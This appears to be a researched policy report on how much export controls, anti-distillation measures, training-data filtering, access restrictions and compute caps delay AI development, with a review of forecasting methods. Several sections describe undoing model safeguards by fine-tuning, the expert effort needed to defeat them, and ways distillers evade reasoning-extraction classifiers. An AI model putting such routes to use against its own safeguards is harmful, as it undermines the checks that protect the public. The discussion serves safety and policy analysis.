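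The other evidence on distillation is no better. Olmo 3, an open model, beat comparable models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People preferred the full GPT-5 to its mini version only 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some other tests. Distillation also works less well when the model being trained is smaller. After distillation from R1, the version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

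Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. IFP's factor of four is consistent with that, but so are two and eight. Losing a twofold saving would set Chinese developers back 3.3 months, and losing an eightfold saving would set them back 9.8. They are seven months behind today, so without distillation they might be 10 to 17 months behind. Saif Khan, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double, but he starts from a gap of three to six months, so his estimate is under a year.

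ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months from following the Americans, because distillation is only one of the ways they benefit. It prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments much more cheaply. It can also copy methods that others have already proved, or steal a model's weights. ChinaTalk puts the true gap at nine months, so without drafting the gap would be more than 15 months, which is longer than the 13 months that IFP attributes to chips. Either chips matter more than IFP thinks, or something else is also holding Chinese developers back.

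Some researchers think the effect of distillation is exaggerated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Chan told a US House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Epoch AI says a developer still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings. If these sceptics are right, cutting off distillation would delay Chinese developers by much less than 6.5 months.

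### Measures against distillation

Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages linked to five Chinese companies over five months. A Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the use of US models to train Chinese ones had spread from research into ordinary industry.

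Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. Anthropic says its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and Hindustan Times reports the measures might cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

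Cutting the data by 90% could reduce its benefit by less than 90%. A tenth of 180 million messages is 18 million, slightly more than the total that caused alarm in February. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, although matching a frontier model takes far more.

Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training other models on these reconstructions greatly improved them. Coding is especially hard to protect because the customer sees every action Claude takes when it edits files and runs tests on their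 computer. A follower can run the code to check it and train on whatever works, without needing the hidden reasoning.

The gap may nevertheless be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates it at up to nine months, compared with three to six in September. Any growth can't be attributed entirely to the measures against distillation, because the US government tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, and having fewer chips reportedly led Z.ai to postpone releases. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it would benefit commercially from both policies. IFP's figure of 13 months is near the bottom of that range.

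### What followers do when leaders slow down

A restriction that applies only in the United States would also affect Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy. In December 2026, ChinaTalk considered two ways American companies might slow down.

In one scenario, the government limits developers' compute or their use of AI for research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability multiplies the compute required. For example, a 15% cap would reduce the American advantage in R&D compute from 16-fold to 3.7-fold, if Chinese developers didn't change how they divide their chips. At 3.3 months per doubling, that advantage would be worth about six months instead of 13.

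The outcome then depends on how distillation works when the gap is small. The United States stays three months ahead if distillation always recovers half of the lead, but loses its lead if distillation is always worth four times the chips. It seems more likely that the benefit shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder banned the company's AI division from distilling competitors' models, partly because he thought that copying Claude could close the gap but would rarely lead to overtaking it. Even so, three months is a small lead given how uncertain the inputs are.

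In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release each model. If following the Americans saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay releases by an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months' worth of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between American and Chinese developers would probably stay the same or widen.

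If American developers held their models longer before release, release dates would hide the effect on their lead over Chinese developers. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and now hold their models for two months, so the gap between release dates is seven months. If they hold models for eight months and Chinese developers fall another six months behind, the lead grows to 15 months but the gap between release dates stays at seven. If Chinese developers don't fall further behind, the lead stays at nine months but the gap between release dates shrinks to one.

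Starting from a raw American lead of four to eight months, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted completely. The group expects catching up to take longer than the lead itself because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms, but it does not show how it arrived at a year. Together, these figures imply that Chinese developers working alone would advance at between a third and two thirds of the American pace.

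If China needs a year to catch up with the United States, a year is the longest the United States could pause without losing its lead, but the pause could delay a dangerous capability by more than that. Suppose that China is seven months behind and needs 12 months to draw level, and that a dangerous milestone is nine months beyond today's American frontier. If the United States pauses now and resumes at its old pace as soon as China draws level, it reaches the milestone after 21 months instead of nine, a delay of a year. If it never resumes and China continues at the same slow pace, China reaches the milestone after about 27 months, a delay of a year and a half.

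American politicians might end the halt long before that. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, nobody had a clear answer.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

All these estimates assume that fewer chips mean slower progress. Some people draw the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, although Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much computation to train. A company with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that save computation. It can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs it less than it would cost a company training much larger models. If scarcity has this effect, developers under a compute cap would recover some of the lost progress, and the cap would add less time than these estimates suggest.

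Epoch AI replies that finding better algorithms also takes chips. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, partly to check that new methods still work at a larger scale. Some of the best methods also save more computation in larger training runs, so they help companies with many chips the most. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Google and OpenAI, which have a lot of compute, developed the transformer, the laws that relate performance to scale, and reasoning models.

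American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and use its ideas. If both sides adopt the same efficient method, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Efficient Chinese models therefore do not show that scarcity produces faster innovation, and a follower should need less compute anyway. However, a few months of ordinary software progress would explain only a small part of a tenfold saving. The rest might reflect ingenuity, the use of other companies' models, or an error in the guess about o1.

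The argument partly holds for a cap on compute. In the AI Futures Project's simulation of a tenfold cut in compute, more efficient software made up for part of the loss, but progress was still several times slower.

### Money, leaks and the missing counterfactual

Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these differences would give American companies 6.4 times as much compute. At IFP's rate, the higher price accounts for about two months of lag and the lower spending for about six and a half.

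On that reading, most of the lag comes from a lack of money and little from the restriction itself, but the two are hard to separate. A company with weaker models earns less and attracts less investment, and some chips are unavailable to Chinese buyers at any price. Talent also differs, though the advantage is less one-sided. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, but Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some Chinese companies may also care more about making cheap models than about making the most capable ones.

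The restriction has also been leaky. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that their developers can use only about ten times as much. Chinese companies narrow the gap by buying chips that the US government has approved for sale, smuggling others, ordering from foreign factories through intermediaries, and renting chips abroad. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If the controls had no leaks, a 50- to 100-fold advantage would amount to a lead of 18 to 22 months at IFP's rate. The measured lag therefore reflects a partly enforced restriction, and a well-enforced compute cap could delay a developer longer.

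The rules have changed repeatedly too. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying it. They instead bought more than a million graphics cards that fell just under the limits. On 16 November, the United States announced further restrictions. A model released this winter reflects the chips its developer could get many months earlier, so changes in the gap are hard to match to changes in the rules.

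Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not measure the delay, because nobody can observe when Chinese developers would have reached a milestone without the controls. The controls may also have helped the leaders. AI chips are in short supply, so American customers buy most of the chips that China cannot. Suppose the controls slowed Chinese developers by four months and sped up American ones by two. The gap would grow by six months even though China was delayed by only four, and the most dangerous capabilities would arrive two months sooner. A cap that applied to everyone would not speed up the leaders in this way, and it would leave no unrestricted leader for the others to copy.

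## Experiments on safeguards and restricted access

Some restrictions act on a single model or its users, so researchers can observe what happens with and without them. The researchers compare models that differ only in a safeguard, or groups of people who differ only in whether they may use AI, on the same task. The difference in effort, time or success is the effect of the restriction.

Built-in safeguards and access restrictions delay outsiders who want a model's help with something dangerous, such as a biological weapon. They hardly slow the developer's own research, so these experiments concern a different milestone from the ones above. Because researchers can't safely test dangerous uses directly, they measure harmless stand-ins.

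### Removing hazardous text from the training data

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who holds its weights can usually recover it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether this knowledge is harder to obtain this way if hazardous text is removed from the pretraining data.

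Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

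The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the hazardous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

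Filtering does not help if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the AI.

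Ten thousand steps, or 305 million tokens, is only about one 1,800th of the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50, if the data are already available. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, but they expect the data to be harder to obtain. The biology dataset they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

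### Stronger filters, measured in seconds

Later studies made filtering more effective, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. They report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

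At tenfold annual growth in effective compute, a factor of 7,000 is 3.8 years of progress. That figure applies only to a model nobody has tampered with, so it should not be taken as the delay. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their model on medical papers, it needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model treated with unlearning, a method that tries to make a finished model forget. Because unlearning is easy to undo, 13 times as much resistance to fine-tuning is still modest.

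In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one. Adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million, 20 times as many. In a model a ninth of the size, suppression raised the number of tokens only threefold, so its advantage may keep growing in larger models.

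Converting those tokens into time gives a less impressive result. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, so 2.09 million tokens require

6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 operations

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does that in about 32 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds to undo the filter alone. On a model this small, the twentyfold improvement adds only about half a minute.

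Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning the models on the missing data restored their performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost less than $80.

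The cost was only about $15 for a model roughly a fifth of the size. If it stayed proportional to size, the cost for a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would be $5,000 to $8,000. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but two sizes are a weak basis for extrapolation. Their estimate also leaves out finding and preparing the data. They consider this omission reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant data are public.

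### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A safeguard on a model can only delay people the model would have helped. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much models helped novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

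Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus modelled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

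Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, and how much sooner the AI group succeeded on average. For people who never succeeded, the average counts the time until the end of the study.

| Task | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | Days saved with AI (95% interval) |
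|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 3.3 (−3.7 to 10.2) |
| Growing cells | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −0.4 (−2.3 to 1.5) |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.4 (−1.2 to 4.0) |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |
| All three main tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −0.1 (−1.5 to 1.3) |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As in METR's trial of software developers, the benefit was much smaller than the benchmarks would have suggested.

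### What the trial implies about denying access

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out that AI helped these novices. If it didn't help them at all, denying them access would have added no time. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

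The last row of the table, which gives days saved, is easy to misread for the same reason. More than 90% of both groups never completed the three tasks, so nearly everyone counts as having taken the full eight weeks. The average would barely change even if AI made a large difference to the few who could finish, so the narrow interval does not rule out AI saving those people more than a day or two.

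In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose that a task takes 12 months on average without AI and that the chance of success is the same every month. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, the task takes 8.5 months with AI, so denying access adds 3.5 months. At the top of the interval, denying access adds 7.4 months. At the bottom, AI is a hindrance, and denying access brings success four months sooner. The trial therefore leaves open whether denying access would cause a delay.

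Results could be quite different in late 2026. The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that newer AI agents consistently matched or outperformed PhD biologists at well-documented technical procedures on a computer. Some of those procedures resemble tasks that the mid-2025 models got wrong in the trial. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. Handling cells without contaminating them still takes practice, so AI's benefit has probably grown more for design than for hands-on lab work.

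The more AI helps people, the more effective it would be to deny them access, but only to models they have not already downloaded. A restriction introduced now would remove only the extra help that the newest models give over the best downloadable ones, and no trial has measured that difference.

### From effort to calendar time

Training steps, tokens and expert hours measure the part of a project that a safeguard makes harder. How much the whole project slows down also depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a project takes a year, including five hours of fine-tuning to undo a safeguard. A safeguard that requires 20 times as much fine-tuning adds 95 hours, or about four days, which lengthens the project by a factor of only 1.01.

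The same safeguard could add much more time if it forces someone to gather data they would not otherwise have needed. If collecting and checking the right texts takes three months, the safeguard may add that long. It adds nothing if the person can do this work while waiting for laboratory equipment that takes longer to arrive. An experiment that starts with the data ready would record the same number of training steps in every case.

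Hong and colleagues likewise gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and did not ask them to combine the steps into one project. Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory could take longer than the tasks themselves. People face these obstacles with or without AI, so they lengthen the project but do not necessarily increase the delay from a safeguard. If AI helps people overcome them, the trial underestimates how much time denying access to AI would add.

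Getting around safeguards is starting to require less skill. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black of the research centre GovAI argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people do this by modifying biological AI models or building new ones. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no previous experience in biology, used Claude Code over two days to repeat an earlier test of the safeguards on a biological AI model. This is one of the few results reported in calendar time, but it comes from one person who knew how to train AI models.

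Developers can also withhold a tool altogether. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild three biological AI tools from public descriptions. The agents nearly matched the performance of one original tool and matched or exceeded that of another, but did not clearly succeed with the third. Withholding the code for the first two would therefore add little time for someone who already had the training data and chips, which the experiment gave the agents.

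Another problem with expert hours is that several people can share them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference, in government tests, in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. If the effort rose from 1 hour to 40, one expert would need a working week, but five experts might need a day. Once someone publishes an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, nobody else has to repeat the work.

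People can also switch to a different model. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and found that the cost of reliably defeating their safeguards differed more than a hundredfold. If two models are equally useful for a dangerous task, the time that safeguards add depends on the weaker one:

delay = the shorter of (time to defeat the safeguard, time until an equally capable alternative is available)

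AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose that a new closed model's safeguards would hold for ten months. If the same lag applied to the dangerous task, and the open-weight model had no effective safeguards, the delay would be four to seven months. Making the closed model's safeguards hold for 20 months would not lengthen it. Adding safeguards to the open-weight model that held for three months would raise the delay to between seven and ten months, provided that no other model could be used instead.

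## How uncertain estimates are calculated, challenged and put to policymakers

Most published estimates of delay come from simulating AI development with and without a restriction, thousands of times with different parameter values. Forecasters use simulations because nobody can observe both outcomes in reality. The estimated delay depends on how they compare and summarise the simulated futures.

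### Comparing each future with itself

Suppose a simulation produces two equally likely futures. In one, AI progress is fast, and a restriction delays the milestone from 2028 to 2029. In the other, progress is slow, and the same restriction delays the milestone from 2035 to 2038. The arrival dates without the restriction are seven years apart, but the delays are one year and three years, a difference of two years.

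To estimate the delay, a forecaster has to simulate each possible future with and without the restriction, keep everything else the same, and subtract the date without the restriction from the date with it. Subtracting dates from different futures gives meaningless results. For example, subtracting 2028 (without the restriction) in one future from 2038 (with it) in another gives a delay of ten years, while subtracting 2035 (without) from 2029 (with) suggests that the restriction brings the milestone forward by six years.

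If T₀ is the arrival date without the restriction and T₁ the date with it, then

variance of delay = variance of T₁ + variance of T₀ − 2 × covariance of T₁ and T₀

In the example, the variance of the delay is 20.25 + 12.25 − 31.5 = 1, so the standard deviation is one year. A forecaster who left out the covariance would get 5.7 years. Someone can therefore be very uncertain about when dangerous AI will arrive but much less uncertain about the delay.

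The choice of summary statistic also matters, because the average delay always equals the difference between the average dates, but the median delay may not equal the difference between the median dates. Suppose that a restriction moves the milestone from 2027 to 2029 in one scenario, from 2030 to 2031 in another, and from 2040 to 2045 in a third. The median date moves by one year, from 2030 to 2031, but the median delay is two years.

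A median delay can mislead when the restriction comes too late in some futures. If AI reaches the milestone before the restriction starts in 60% of futures, the median delay is zero, even if the restriction adds three years in all the others. Giving the share of futures with no delay and the median delay in the rest would be more informative.

Some published dates come from a single run with every parameter at its median, which can differ from the median of many runs. Suppose development has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. With both stages at their median, development takes 4 years. But five of the nine possible combinations take 7 years or more, so the median total is 7 years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two kinds of result separately because they sometimes differ significantly.

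Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a forecast of when AI will arrive if governments restrict it may not tell policymakers how much the restriction would delay AI. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is advancing quickly. In the example with two futures, suppose they restrict it 80% of the time if progress is fast and 20% of the time if it is slow. The average arrival date is then 2030.8 with a restriction and 2033.6 without one. The restriction appears to speed AI up by almost three years, although it slows AI down in both futures.

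AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and could make conditional forecasts cheap. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

### What an interval from one model leaves out

Varying a model's parameters does not capture structural uncertainty, or doubt about the equations themselves. This uncertainty affects several estimates of delay. In the trend model, for example, fitting a slightly different curve to the same 30 data points raised the estimated delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

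Comparing different methods gives some idea of how large the uncertainty is. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The table adds the delay from a cap that takes effect in January 2027 and cuts the pace of progress to a third, roughly the effect of a 15% cap on capabilities R&D.

| Method | SAR without a cap | Delay from the cap |
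|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of AI's effect | February 2027 | 2–3 months |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | 12–16 months |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 | Almost 2 years |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | 3 years |

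Estimates of the delay from the same cap range from a few months to three years, depending on the method. The three-year estimate is probably too high, because a growing stock of chips would weaken a cap on shares over that time.

A forecaster can combine models by giving each a weight. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their averages. Suppose one model gives a delay of 4 months with a standard deviation of 1, and another gives 12 months with a standard deviation of 2. With equal weights, the average is 8 months and the standard deviation is 4.3, more than twice that of either model.

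This works best when the models are independent, but few in this field are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes one of its researchers' models as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project took many of its modelling choices from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The two projections for waiting periods also both use the AI Futures Model.

New observations can reveal such errors. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's investigation of Anthropic implies that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Suppose that someone was 80% confident in that model, and that the alternatives gave the observation a 30% chance. Their confidence should then fall to

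(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

The 1.7 is itself uncertain, though, and the observation would be less surprising near the bottom of METR's range.

The method in the first row of the table discards every simulated future that does not match the surprising observation. This is a standard way to update a forecast, but it keeps the same equations. If fewer than 4% of the futures remain, they may match the observation for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for changes to the equations that could explain the error, but reached no firm conclusion.

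### How far the baseline moves

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts about once a quarter. These are the median dates for an Automated Coder from its two best-known forecasters in 2026:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November, both thought that even a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

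Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change partly to data, including METR's new set of tasks and results for three new models. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this judgment brings the milestone forward by about six months, more than a third of the total change.

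In 2025 the forecasts had moved in the opposite direction, toward later dates. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly TED-AI, went from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later. Lifland's went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035. Changes over longer periods are much larger, as Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018. The forecasters seem willing to revise their estimates in both directions, but a baseline that can shift by three years within twelve months is a weak basis for estimating a delay measured in months.

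The baseline affects a cap's delay much more than its slowdown factor, so if both figures were published, officials could recalculate the delay when the baseline changes. This works less well for a waiting period, because its slowdown factor also rises if AI help is improving faster than forecasters thought.

### titotal's critique of AI 2027

The most detailed outside examination of such a forecast concerned an earlier model. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The project also released an accompanying model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist who writes as titotal read the code and concluded, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), that the model had little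 empirical or theoretical support.

The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. It started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which would double in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point, even a nanosecond. When a Reddit user set the initial time horizon to 15 nanoseconds and ran the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median was 2035.

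The simulation was supposed to represent uncertainty, but it also assumed that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. If the reduction is 5%, the 45 months become 90, and if it is 15%, they become 30. An interval that leaves out uncertainty about such an influential parameter will be too narrow.

titotal found several other problems:

- When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made it only 3–30% faster.
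- The forecasters had fitted a curve to a benchmark of research engineering, but the simulation did not use the result. They had entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the top score.
- A graph that the forecasters shared widely did not come from the model.

To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's time horizons. The dates below are for a superhuman coder. They use the 80% time horizons that two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland, thought it would need.

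| Curve | 1.5 months needed (Jurkovic) | 10 years needed (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster trend of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The growth rate rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

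The two fastest curves have since proved wrong. The best models measured in 2026 had an 80% time horizon of three to four hours, far short of 1.5 months. The other curves are still possible.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that many different curves fit the data. Correcting the one bug that titotal directly identified, in how the model calculated AI's effect on research, moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

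They nevertheless defended the idea behind the disputed curve. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year task would need to learn little more to handle a 2,000-year one. These arguments support some eventual acceleration, but they don't show that each doubling will take exactly 10% less time than the last, starting in 2025.

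They disagreed more broadly about whether anyone should act on such models. titotal wanted strong theoretical or empirical support first, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that physics allows more certainty than AI forecasting ever will, and that people who reject models fall back on intuition. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, assumes something about when AI will transform the job market, even if they never put a number on it. Another commentator, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

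titotal was right about the model, as the corrections of more than two years show. But that does not mean the true date is later. The forecasters' next model, published in December 2025, predicted full coding automation 3–5 years later than the old one, and within a year it turned out to have underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research. Policymakers can accept that such a model is useful and still refuse to rely on a policy that works only if the model is accurate to within a few months.

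### "Only 126 days", "2 to 3 days" and "very substantial"

Readers met three very different descriptions of Anthropic's announcement of 30 November, all within a few days. They answer different questions.

The 126 days in the title of Gould and Bostock's essay are "only" 126 compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for. The title leaves out both this comparison and the uncertainty of the result. "About four months", which also appears in the essay, is a better description because the result could easily be wrong by months.

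Lifland's "2 to 3 days" is a median, not an uncertainty interval, and it applies to the postponed training run rather than the waiting period. It is not an overall verdict on Anthropic's plans. Lifland also called the company's 14-day wait "non-negligible" and saw value in practising the technique.

Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" compared with the gaps between competing companies. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, repeated his comparison but gave no estimate of how much later dangerous AI would arrive, so a reader could easily assume that it would also arrive six weeks later.

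UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) included a qualification from the notes to Amodei's essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. In Lifland's projection, this research offsets about 94% of the delay to dangerous capabilities, leaving 2.5 of 42 days. Both statements could be true, but they give very different impressions of how much delay would remain.

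In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) offered a simpler calculation. He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost control, and that all progress would stop for 14 days after each one. That gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days, compared with Gould and Bostock's 37. Research would continue during the wait, so Häggström's estimate is probably too high. But readers can easily check his calculation and change its assumptions. With three generations instead of six, for example, the delay is 42 days.

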